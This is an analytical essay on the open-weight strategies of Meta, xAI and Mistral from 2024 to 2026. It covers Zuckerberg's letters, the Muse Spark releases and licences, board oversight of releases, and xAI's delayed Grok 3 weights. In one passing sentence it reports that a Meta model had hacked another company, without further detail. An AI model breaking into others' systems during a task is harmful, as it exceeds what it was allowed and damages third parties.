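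Meanwhile, the people who had run Llama were losing influence. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, stopped overseeing the AI division after the Llama 4 release, according to CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025). Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist and an outspoken advocate of open models, decided to leave after Meta cut 600 jobs in the new organisation that October. Meta's policy couldn't have changed without Zuckerberg, who picked the new staff and controls a majority of the company's votes, so the staff changes alone don't explain it.

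### The July 2025 letter

Zuckerberg set out his new plans in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short public letter dated 30 July 2025. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems slowly improve themselves, and that superintelligence was now in sight. He wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence that knew them well and helped them with their own goals, often through devices such as smart glasses.

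He mentioned open source once, near the end. He said that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared with the world as broadly as possible, but warned that it would "raise novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to reduce the risks and be careful about what it open-sourced. He then returned to the need to empower people as much as possible.

Zuckerberg didn't say what the new safety concerns were, or which of them Meta could reduce by keeping weights private. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, included the risk that AI becomes "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". But Zuckerberg used that phrase to describe how other companies might use AI, and closing Meta's own models would do nothing to stop them.

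He did not repeat his 2024 arguments that open models were safer, or tell readers who had been persuaded by them what had changed. He might have had a good explanation, since defenders with more computers may lose their advantage once an attacker has a system that can improve itself.

Zuckerberg also left out the business case. He didn't mention Linux, making Llama an industry standard, or getting cheaper and better tools from outside developers. He also dropped the claim, which Nolan quoted from the 2024 letter for comparison, that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue". That claim would stop being true if Meta started selling its models, though omissions from such a short letter may not mean much.

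Zuckerberg still wanted to share AI widely, but he now proposed to deliver it to billions of people through Meta's products. In 2024 he had wanted developers to have their own copies of the model, so that no supplier could change it or cut them off. Meta can do both to people who use a personal assistant on its servers.

### "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed"

Later that day Zuckerberg spoke to investors. Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked him how his thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and pushed for greater returns on its spending. Zuckerberg answered that he didn't think it had particularly changed, since Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed. He expected Meta to "continue to produce and share leading open source models" (Meta, 2025).

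He then gave two reasons for withholding some of them. Some models were becoming so big that few other people could use them, so releasing them might be "primarily helping competitors". Meta would also have to take different safety concerns seriously, he said, as AI approached real superintelligence.

The argument about size is as weak as it was when OpenAI made it about GPT-3. People who can't run a very large model themselves can pay a cloud company to run it, and Meta had already released the largest Llama 3.1 model despite its size.

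His worry about helping competitors is harder to reconcile with his 2024 letter, in which he wrote that releasing any one model would give rivals little advantage. A year later Meta was further behind, so its rivals should have had even less to learn from it. The worry makes more sense if he was thinking of the models he hoped his new team would build.

Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reported that Zuckerberg had acknowledged a possible shift and played it down. A commentator for Advisor Perspectives (2025) wrote that he had changed course, and that the day's announcements helped Meta avoid what might have looked like an embarrassing admission that its first approach had been misguided. His thinking could still have been the same, since he had told Patel in 2024 that he would release models as long as doing so helped Meta, and that test could give a different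 answer in 2025. But he had told investors about a general habit of keeping some things private, while developers cared about the best Llama model, which Meta had published every time.

### From Avocado to Muse Spark

By December 2025 Zuckerberg was turning the company towards a model that customers would pay to use, and the lab was working on one code-named Avocado. Bloomberg and CNBC reported within a day of each other that Meta might keep it closed. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) cited people familiar with the plans, who said the reason was that Meta could control a closed model tightly and sell access to it.

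CNBC's sources put more weight on the failure of Llama 4, which they called a significant catalyst. They also said some people at Meta were upset that DeepSeek had used parts of Llama's architecture in R1. Zuckerberg seemed to have lost interest in the Llama brand too. He devoted a whole section of his opening remarks on the January earnings call to Llama, but mentioned it only once on the October call.

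Avocado was late. Many employees had expected it before the end of 2025, and Meta then aimed for the first quarter of 2026. In March, the New York Times reported that the model had fallen short of leading models in reasoning, programming and writing. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests*, Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Google's Gemini but hadn't decided to. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that Meta must never depend on a competitor's closed model, so the discussion suggests how worried they were. Reuters' *Meta pushes AI model ‘Avocado’ rollout to May or later, NYT reports* (2026) reported that Avocado's performance was between that of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, and that its release was expected in May or June.

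Meta launched it earlier than that, on 8 April 2026, under the name Muse Spark. Anyone could use the model free in the Meta AI app and on Meta's website, possibly with usage limits, and Meta said it would add the model to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and its smart glasses. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) offered selected users a private preview of the API, but nobody outside Meta could download the weights. Kahn pointed out that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, whose APIs are open to any customer. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the launch as a pivot away from open source. Meta's shares rose 6 percent that day, though investors may have cared far more about the model's quality than about whether its weights were open.

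The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single score. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the new model 52, compared with 57 for the leaders and 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. Some of the jump from 18 to 52 came from comparing a reasoning model with one that answered at once, but Meta had clearly made up a lot of ground in a year. (These scores are comparable only with one another. By July the firm listed the same Muse Spark at 43 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). It also listed GPT-5.4, which had beaten Muse Spark's 52 in April, at 51, so it had evidently made the index harder.)

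### What Meta said about opening it later

Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing sources, that Meta planned to eventually offer versions of its new models under an open-source licence. According to Axios, Meta wasn't opening them at once because it first wanted to keep some parts proprietary and make sure that an open version wouldn't add new safety risks. Wang also indicated that some of the largest new models would stay closed for good.

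According to the same sources, Wang believed Meta could help democratise AI and give developers an American open model. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI were concentrating on governments and businesses, while Meta wanted to reach consumers worldwide. Axios judged that Meta was hedging, wanting to be open enough to win over developers but closed wherever it thought its biggest models gave it an advantage.

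Meta's public statements on launch day were hopeful and vague. Wang wrote on X of "plans to open-source future versions", as eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google* reported. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Neither statement, as quoted, includes a date or commits Meta to opening its best model. Both are forecasts rather than dated promises. (Meta did resume open releases in August, once the lab was "up and running", in Axios' phrase.)

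Meta hadn't broken a promise by keeping Muse Spark's weights closed. But developers who had followed Zuckerberg's 2024 advice to build on Llama for the long term now had a year-old model that scored 18, and no release date for its replacement.

### Why Meta kept the weights

#### Planned revenue

Muse Spark was free for consumers to use, and Meta didn't sell API access to it at launch, so it had no model sales to protect. On the July 2025 earnings call, its finance chief, Susan Li, had said that generative AI wouldn't be a meaningful source of revenue in 2025 or 2026. At first sight, this is evidence against the idea that Meta closed the model to make money from it.

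The idea became more plausible three months later, in July 2026, when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 and began selling access to its models for the first time. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes the offering as a low-cost alternative to Meta's competitors. Bloomberg had reported seven months earlier that Meta planned to sell access, so this motive isn't just a guess made in hindsight.

A company that expects to start selling access soon also has good reason not to publish weights now, because it can't take them back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sees a one-in-four chance of building a $4 billion business from model sales, and that free weights would destroy 60 percent of it. The expected loss from a release is a quarter of $2.4 billion, or $600 million. If the company would gain only $500 million from a release, it should wait, even though it has sold nothing and probably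 never will. Meta also planned to compete on price, and customers who choose a model because it is cheap are the most likely to switch to a free one.

Revenue from consumers is a much weaker reason to withhold the weights. Publishing them wouldn't lead people who ask Muse Spark questions in WhatsApp to run the model on their own servers. Meta hoped to stand out with features such as a shopping mode, which combines the model with what Meta knows about a user's interests, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). A rival with the weights still wouldn't have the user data. The same is true for agents that act for people inside Meta's apps. Zuckerberg had told investors in 2024 that open models did little to make Meta's products less distinctive, and this was probably still true of these products.

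#### The cost of training

In July 2025 Meta expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion that year on data centres and other long-lived equipment, about $30 billion more than the year before. By January 2026 it planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026.

The cost of training a model gives a company only an indirect reason to withhold it. The company has already spent the money by the time the model exists, but high costs make investors ask how it will earn the money back. Anmuth's question about open source was partly about returns. In June 2026 an analyst at the investment bank William Blair was still asking for more proof that Meta could sell its AI, in a CNBC report that Slashdot's *Will Meta's $14 Billion Bet on AI Ever Pay Off?* reproduced. Meta's advertising business also uses much of the equipment, so the totals overstate what the Muse models cost.

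#### Rivals building on Llama

The complaint about R1 is believable, but it is a weak reason for withholding a model. Zuckerberg had wanted other companies to build on Llama, and a company can copy an architecture from a published description without downloading the weights. Meta itself also used other companies' open-weight models, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, to help train Avocado, according to The Decoder's account of the Bloomberg report.

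Meta had new methods to protect in 2026. It said that improvements in model architecture, training and data selection let it match the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. Anyone who downloaded Muse Spark would see its architecture and could train their own model on its outputs, but they wouldn't see the training process or the data. If Meta wanted to hide the architecture, that would fit the report that it meant to keep some pieces proprietary, but no one has said which ones.

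#### Safety

In his letter, Zuckerberg gave superintelligence as the reason to be careful, and Muse Spark was far from superintelligent. A Meta executive told Axios that it wasn't a new state of the art. So the condition Zuckerberg had described to Patel in 2024, a qualitatively new capability that would be irresponsible to release, doesn't seem to have been met either.

Meta reported that Muse Spark was within safe margins in every category of extreme risk it had measured, "given its deployment context". A model that passes safety tests behind Meta's own filters can still fail them when people download it and run it without those filters. Meta may therefore have needed more tests before it could open the model responsibly, as Axios' sources said. That would explain a delay of some months, but it wouldn't explain why Meta had planned to keep its largest models closed even before anyone had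 tested them.

The revenue explanation has the best support, because journalists reported the plan before Meta carried it out. It still relies on anonymous sources, and it doesn't rule out the other explanations. Zuckerberg's argument about size, however, doesn't explain why Meta withheld Muse Spark, which the company described as "small and fast by design".

### Closing a model while behind

Toner's pattern, in which leaders keep their models closed and companies that can't compete at the frontier open theirs, fits OpenAI in 2025 and Meta up to Llama 4, but not Muse Spark. Meta knew it was behind when it closed the model, and admitted to gaps in coding and long autonomous tasks. A month after the launch, Wang was still trying to convince his interviewers that Meta could catch up, according to the description of Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026).

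One could reply that the pattern doesn't apply because Meta trailed the best closed models but was ahead among open ones. Muse Spark scored below the closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but above GLM-5.1, a leading Chinese open-weight model. If Meta had published its weights, customers would have gained something they couldn't download elsewhere. A company with a model between those two groups can expect to sell access to people who want something better than the free models and cheaper than the best.

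Meta also had less to gain from releasing its best model openly than in 2024, because Llama 4 had disappointed developers, who now had other open models to choose from. But a good open model might have won them back, which gave Meta a reason for an open release that a company with a better reputation wouldn't have.

This defence of the strategic explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the explanation predicted the closure. Someone who looked in early 2026 only at Meta's advertising income, its negligible model sales and its place in the rankings would have expected open weights. To expect the closure, they would also have had to take seriously the December reports that Meta meant to sell access. A company's plans therefore matter as much as its current business, and outsiders usually know much less about them.

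## Meta, July to October 2026: open weights again

In July 2026 Meta started selling access to its models, which Aragon Research's *Meta Monetizes AI with Muse Spark 1.1 Developer Release* described as a change to the company's traditional open-source strategy. By mid-August Meta had released one new open-weight model and promised another.

Meta began its publicity before it released the models. On 23 July Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reported that Meta had launched a media campaign, including a video ad, with the theme "the future is for everyone". On 28 July the Wall Street Journal ran an opinion piece by Zuckerberg, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). On 5 August Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model.

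On 10 August, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. It also published a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and a letter of about 6,500 words from Zuckerberg, *The Future is for Everyone*. Customers who had just signed up to pay for Muse Spark 1.2 learned within five days that they would soon be able to download it. Meta had been selling API access for only about a month and had few sales to protect. A company with large API sales would be unlikely to make the same promise.

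Meta distilled Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, from Muse Spark. Meta says it built the model for local agents, programs that carry out tasks on the user's own machine. The weights would fill 15 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, roughly what OpenAI used for gpt-oss, so a good laptop could hold them. Meta chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which is much more permissive than any licence it had written for Llama.

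### The argument from balance of power

Zuckerberg's main claim in the letter is that people will be safest if nobody has far more powerful AI than everyone else. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about hacking. A single person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems.

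He rejects the idea of building one superintelligence with good values, arguing that people disagree about values, so a single system would have to favour some over others. He would rather have many agents that each serve their own user, and several AI companies whose models differ enough to check one another. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for the leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

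This argument is for giving many people access to AI, and most of the access Zuckerberg offers is through Meta. He promises free AI agents for billions of people, an auction where users can buy more computing, and a private mode that would stop even Meta from reading their information. None of this requires Meta to publish weights. He discusses open source only in one short paragraph in his list of policies and a few more paragraphs on American competitiveness.

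But if billions of people depended on agents that Meta runs, Meta would have a great deal of power over those people. Even with the private mode, it could change or withdraw an agent. It couldn't do that to people who have the weights, so the balance-of-power argument supports open weights more strongly than Zuckerberg says. The argument is strongest for Meta's best model, because that model would give Meta the greatest advantage.

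In the examples of the lawyer and the hacker, Zuckerberg also assumes that people with the same model have the same power. But elsewhere in the letter he expects the police and other defenders to beat criminals because they will have more computing and so get more intelligence "from the same models". A rich litigant could likewise outspend a poor one on computing, which Meta would sell at its auction.

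Zuckerberg is less confident about biological and chemical weapons. He says there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is, and that if harmful examples start to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could change a model on its own servers, but not the copies of an open model that people had already downloaded. He also wants tighter control of dangerous physical materials and faster approval of new treatments, which would help whether or not the weights were public.

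He acknowledges a harder problem, which is that an AI that improves itself might become so efficient that it could command more intelligence than everyone else combined with only a fraction of the world's computers. He answers that companies like Meta need enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement while still using most of it for people's own goals. Open weights would help little here, because downloading a model doesn't give people more computing power.

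### What Zuckerberg asked of Washington

Zuckerberg warned that a policy delaying American models by even a month could put American leadership at risk, and he opposed a fixed review before every release. He proposed instead that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of their models during training and lend it engineers to help repair weaknesses in important systems. This was a concession, because officials would see new models earlier than in a pre-release review, but he didn't propose letting them stop a release.

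He also asked for faster construction of power plants and data centres, and for the United States to keep its export controls on chips, which he said had slowed foreign labs. But he opposed restricting Americans' access to foreign open models, which in practice mostly means Chinese ones. He wrote that Americans should be able to use the leading open models "wherever they come from", because a ban would leave them with worse AI and centralise control of it. These positions are compatible, since the United States can make it harder for a Chinese company to train a model and still let Americans use whatever that company publishes.

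Zuckerberg wanted looser rules on training data and distillation so that American open models could catch up. He defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation of their models.

Meta had a lot to gain from these requests. It had reportedly used Alibaba's Qwen and other open models to help train the model that became Muse Spark, and authors had sued it over the books in its training data. It also trailed the companies whose models people most wanted to distil. Earlier, Meta's Llama 2 licence had banned this kind of learning. Meta's view of distillation has suited its competitive position both times, though Zuckerberg's argument may still be right.

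### How his reasons changed

| | July 2024 letter | July 2025 letter | August 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main argument | Open models are good for developers, Meta and the world | Everyone should have a personal superintelligence | Spreading superintelligence widely keeps power balanced |
| Safety | Open models should be safer than closed ones | Superintelligence brings new risks, so Meta must be careful about what it opens | Releasing capable models carries risks, but labs that keep them to themselves are more dangerous |
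| How releasing weights helps Meta | Explained at length | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| What Meta will release | "Committed" to open-source AI | Unspecified | "Some open source models soon" |

The 2026 letter repeats the arguments from 2024 that open models prevent a few companies from holding all the power and that defenders will have more compute than attackers. Zuckerberg did not repeat his claim that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, which had stopped being true the month before the letter.

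The change since 2025 is more striking. Zuckerberg treated the approach of superintelligence that year as a reason to be careful with open source, but a year later, when superintelligence was presumably closer, he treated it as a reason to spread AI as widely as possible. He didn't say whether Meta had solved the "novel safety concerns" he had warned about or had decided they mattered less. Both changes of emphasis came shortly before a matching change in Meta's releases. This counts against the conviction explanation, although he said throughout that he supported open source.

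### The terms of Muse Spark Open

Meta published the promised weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. The company gave this version extra safety training because people could run it outside Meta's control, so it differs slightly from the model API customers had been using.

The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token, which is why Meta could advertise it as running on two Apple desktop computers. The two computers have about a terabyte of memory in total. The weights would need 1.6 terabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so each parameter has to be compressed to about one byte. The computers then read about 42 gigabytes of weights per token, which takes around 0.035 seconds at the memory speed Meta gives, 1.2 terabytes a second. Using all the parameters would take about 0.7 seconds per token, which is too slow for most work.

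In 2025, Zuckerberg gave size as a reason to withhold models, but Muse Spark Open is about twice as big as the largest Llama 3.1 model. Most users will probably rent it from hosting companies that offered it on launch day, such as Together AI and Fireworks.

The Muse Model License is stricter than Muse Glimmer's Apache licence. Meta describes its terms as "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". They include a revenue threshold for companies that host the model, which spares small hosts and gives Meta a way to bargain with large ones, much as the Llama 2 licence led the big cloud companies to make deals. The threshold also protects Meta's API from the competitors most able to undercut it. Zuckerberg's letter had promised "open source" models, but a licence with these limits doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

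Meta called Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date". The leading open-weight models had been Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and the GLM series. Because Meta compared its model only with other US models, its claim could be true even if several of the Chinese models were better.

### What stayed closed

Three days before it released Muse Spark Open, Meta launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls them "our most capable models" and says their base models are larger and stronger than Muse Spark's. Developers could use Muse Wonder through Meta's API or its programming tool, Muse Code. Only Muse Code subscribers could use Muse Wonder Full.

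Meta also had a newer version of Muse Spark. It had already compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full at the launch on 12 October, and its developer site lists *Muse Spark 1.3* among the models it serves. By the time outsiders could download version 1.2, Meta had at least three newer models that they couldn't download. Chen (2026) qualified the reversal in the headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

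Zuckerberg had written in August that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, so "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after ten weeks, about when, by his estimate, withholding them would no longer give it much of a lead over competitors.

This is very different from July 2024, when Meta announced its flagship model and published it the same day. It is closer to what OpenAI did in 2025, when it released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, because both companies gave away a good model as they began selling a better one.

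### Whether Meta's board could stop a release

Zuckerberg wrote in the August letter that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how companies deploy superintelligence. He said Meta's independent board would therefore approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them.

This is Meta's ordinary corporate board, which oversees Zuckerberg as chief executive. It isn't a new outside body like the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to rule on disputed posts. AFP's *Zuckerberg: new Facebook panel can overrule him* (2019) quoted him as saying that the Oversight Board's decisions would be binding even if he disagreed. He made no such statement about model releases. The letter doesn't say whether the directors must finish their review before a release, or what happens if they find a model fails the criteria.

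Meta's board could in principle overrule Zuckerberg and block a release, but he controls most of the shareholder votes, which would normally let him replace the directors. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, holding companies bearing his and his wife's names had about 56.1 percent of the votes on 20 October. That day they approved a change to Meta's charter by written consent, without needing other shareholders' votes. The change creates a class of non-voting shares, which Meta can use to raise money or pay staff without diluting Zuckerberg's control.

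The directors may still have some influence. If they refused to approve a model and Zuckerberg removed them for it, the public would probably find out, and he would look foolish after what he wrote in August. A committee of independent directors also reviewed the share plan before the vote, so he doesn't always act alone. But the arrangement depends on his willingness to be overruled. He acknowledged in the letter that Meta is "a founder-controlled company" and added that the chief executives of the other leading labs also have extensive authority over releases.

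The board's new role also does little to keep Meta's models open. Directors can object to a release on safety grounds, but the letter gives them no power to make Meta publish a model it would rather sell.

### Why Meta released weights again

Critics offered several explanations, mostly in response to the letter. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, an essay on Jeremy Daly's website, called it "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". Meta was spending over $100 billion in 2026, largely on data centres, and needed many people to use AI. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising", though advertising had brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. The complaint is fair for the free agents, since Meta will have to pay for them somehow. It explains less about the open weights, because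 people who run a model on their own machines don't see Meta's ads or use its data centres.

Distribution better explains why Meta released the weights. Meta's API was new and competed with services that developers already used. Releasing Muse Spark Open put the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms in one day. Developers can also run the open model inside Muse Code, where Meta sells subscriptions that include Muse Wonder Full, so some of the people who start with the free model will move to the paid one.

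Meta also had political reasons. It was asking Washington for looser rules on data and distillation, and it could make that case more easily as a supplier of American open models than as another company with a closed one. Zuckerberg needed some goodwill too. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that the letter came days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Austin (2026), a former Meta vice-president of civil rights, wrote in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* that Zuckerberg's vision seemed refreshing "at first glance", but then contrasted it with the company's record.

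Others thought Meta wanted attention after falling behind. Ars Technica called the August announcements "another reboot" of a struggling strategy and said the letter was meant to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) also described the letter as a challenge to those two companies. Meta couldn't yet claim to have the best model, but it could offer developers a recent large model to download, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did.

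Meta's defenders can fairly reply that the company did what it said in April it hoped to do. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* reported that spring that Meta would release its new models closed at first and intended to publish open versions later. Meta followed this plan closely and kept its largest models closed, as Wang had indicated it might. The plan predated the advertising campaign and the hacking incident, so neither can be the reason Meta decided to release open models at all.

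They could still have affected the timing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 could have too, since it came out in July and gave customers a strong open model whether or not Meta released one. The April plan was also partly commercial, because Meta wanted to keep some of its technology proprietary. Meta followed that plan, which showed that it meant what it said about opening later versions, but it had never said it would give up a lead to do so. The strategic explanation fits the result well, since Meta put the fewest conditions on its smallest model, restricted commercial use of the larger one, and withheld the weights of the models it most wanted to sell.

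## xAI and Mistral: early models released, later ones kept back

By October 2026 Meta was publishing a recent model and selling better ones, after changing course twice. Musk's xAI and the French start-up Mistral ended up with similar arrangements, but they had disclosed their plans early on. xAI said it would release each model's weights once it had a replacement, and Mistral said it would sell some models and give others away.

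### Grok-1 and Musk's complaint

When Musk first sued OpenAI, at the end of February 2024, he accused it of abandoning open source. His own company, xAI, was less than a year old and had not published the weights of Grok, the chatbot it offered to paying users of his social network X. On 11 March Musk wrote that xAI would open Grok that week. It did so six days later, according to It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source*.

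xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, a quarter of which it uses for each token. The licence was Apache 2.0. xAI published the base model as it stood in October 2023, before the extra training that made it a chatbot, so outsiders didn't get the Grok that subscribers were talking to. xAI announced Grok-1.5 less than two weeks later.

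The release gave Musk a good answer to anyone who called his lawsuit hypocritical. He may also have believed in openness, but xAI gave up very little by releasing the model, because Mistral had already released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* reported that Mixtral matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard tests.

### Opening a model once its successor is ready

xAI's practice became explicit with the next model. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said it would open Grok 2 once Grok 3 was stable. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* noted that he had presented this approach as a contrast with OpenAI. It also pointed out that xAI could keep its best products exclusive while old models earned it goodwill and free work from developers.

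xAI didn't release Grok 2's weights until 23 August, by which time it had launched Grok 4. Just after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Musk wrote that it was "high time we open sourced Grok 2" and that xAI would do it the following week, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Says xAI Will Open Source Grok 2 Chatbot*. He said his staff had been too busy dealing with urgent problems. The weights came out about a week later than he had said, and Musk called the model Grok 2.5. OpenAI's release may have prompted him to act, although he had promised to release the model six months before.

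xAI was more open than OpenAI in one respect. According to Analytics India Magazine, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka pointed out that xAI had published the full model it used in its own product. OpenAI had built gpt-oss specifically for public release. Outsiders can therefore study Grok 2 to see how a company built its flagship model, though it was the previous year's.

Grok 2's licence was much tighter than Grok-1's. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported at the time that it banned people from using the model to train other large models. A version that xAI (2025) updated that November allows commercial use only within the company's usage policy and makes the permission revocable, whereas Apache's is permanent. Anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright also loses the licence, unless they were sued first. A novelist who found her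 book in the training data, for example, could not sue over it and keep using Grok 2. The drafting is also careless, since one clause bans training other general-purpose models on Grok's outputs, while under another the agreement puts no restrictions on outputs.

Few people have used the model. xAI's *Grok 2* page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, showed 7,813 downloads in a month, against more than three million for gpt-oss-120b, and none of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offered it. According to the page, the files take up about 500 gigabytes and the model needs eight data-centre chips to run.

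### The promise to open Grok 3

Musk made a firmer promise when he released Grok 2.5, saying that xAI would open Grok 3 in about six months. This mattered to developers because Grok 3 was then comparable to Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, which Anthropic and OpenAI were still selling.

Musk's deadline of about six months for opening Grok 3 passed in late February 2026. On 8 February someone asked him on X whether xAI would open the model, and he answered "Yes". This only repeated his pledge, though TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described it as fulfilling the pledge. In July It's FOSS found no sign of the model on Hugging Face. xAI doesn't appear to have released it by early December either, more than nine months after the deadline, so Musk broke his promise even on a generous reading of "about".

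| Model | Users first had access | Weights released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | 4 months |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026 | At least 21 months |

When Musk testified in his trial with OpenAI in late April 2026, the company's lawyer William Savitt asked whether he had made xAI's advanced versions of Grok open source. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to The Verge's courtroom log, which techyes reproduces. The answer was vaguer than his post of the previous August because it gave no date and didn't say which models he meant.

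Musk had publicly criticised OpenAI's closed models since 2020, but his own company did no better. When he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, its newest general-purpose open model was eight months old and had an Apache licence, while xAI's newest dated from 2024 and had a restrictive licence. Musk's defenders can fairly say that the lawsuit was about the terms of charitable donations, and that nobody had given money to xAI on such terms.

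### Why a company might never get round to it

The strategic explanation doesn't easily account for Grok 3, because releasing the model should have lost the company little business. By August 2026 the company, now called SpaceXAI, was selling Grok 4.6, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) described as its flagship. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 scored about even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on the Artificial Analysis index. Hardly any customer who wanted Grok 4.6 would have settled for Grok 3.

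The release rule compares what a company gains with the sales it loses, and both amounts change as a model ages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a new model's weights would lose the company $400 million in sales over the model's life and bring in $300 million in goodwill and adoption. The company should keep the model closed. Six months later, a successor has taken over most of the sales, so a release would lose only $20 million and still bring in $100 million. The company should now release the weights. After eighteen months, nobody pays for the old model, but developers have better free ones, so a release might be worth only $1 million. If preparing the files and having lawyers check them costs $2 million, the company won't release the model.

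Developers have better free models by then. Hugging Face estimated in its autumn 2026 report that open models trailed the best closed ones by two to five months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. A model that was close to the best at launch is therefore still useful to developers three months later, which is roughly how long they waited for Muse Spark 1.2, but after a year or more it is mostly of historical interest.

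xAI might have had other reasons. Companies often build a new model by training an old base further, so publishing Grok 3 could have revealed something about the models that followed. Or Musk's staff may simply have had more urgent work, as he said about Grok 2. None of these reasons is very flattering to the conviction explanation. Someone who thought the public ought to have these models would have found the time.

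xAI kept releasing software as open source. In January 2026 it published the code that ranks posts on X, which it updated in May. In July it published Grok Build, a programming tool that works with its models, hours after disabling a feature that had uploaded users' entire folders to its servers. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes one user who saw the tool upload passwords and private documents. Letting people inspect the code was a sensible response to the uploads, and a free tool also brings customers to the paid models. Neither release included the weights of a newer Grok model.

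### Mistral's case for open models

Three former researchers from Google and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. That September they released their first model, Mistral 7B, under the Apache licence. Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) explained their reasons and said the company's mission was "to spearhead the revolution of open models".

Mistral compared AI to Linux and predicted that open models would overtake closed ones for most uses, as Zuckerberg did ten months later. It argued that open development was the surest way to fight censorship and bias, and that public institutions could audit a model for flaws if they had its weights. It also wanted to offer an alternative to an emerging oligopoly, and criticised "closed and opaque APIs", which could leak a customer's secrets and left the provider in control of the model's output.

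As a new company, Mistral had good commercial reasons to say this. It had no model sales to lose and no reputation, and anyone could download its model and see that it was good. Within months of its founding, it was valued in the billions.

Mistral also said in its 2023 statement that it would "release the strongest open models in parallel to developing our commercial offering". Paying customers would get optimised proprietary models, with the weights and code, to run on their own premises or in a private cloud. Mistral mentioned hosted services too, but said much less about them. So it announced from the start that some of its models would cost money, but not that its best model would be available only through an API.

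### Mistral Large and the Microsoft deal

From December 2023, Mistral offered a prototype, Mistral Medium, only through its API, and few people objected. Controversy came on 26 February 2024, when Mistral launched a closed flagship model, Mistral Large, and a partnership with Microsoft. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to Mistral's website, the model "won't be open". In announcing the deal, Microsoft praised Mistral's commitment to the open-source community.

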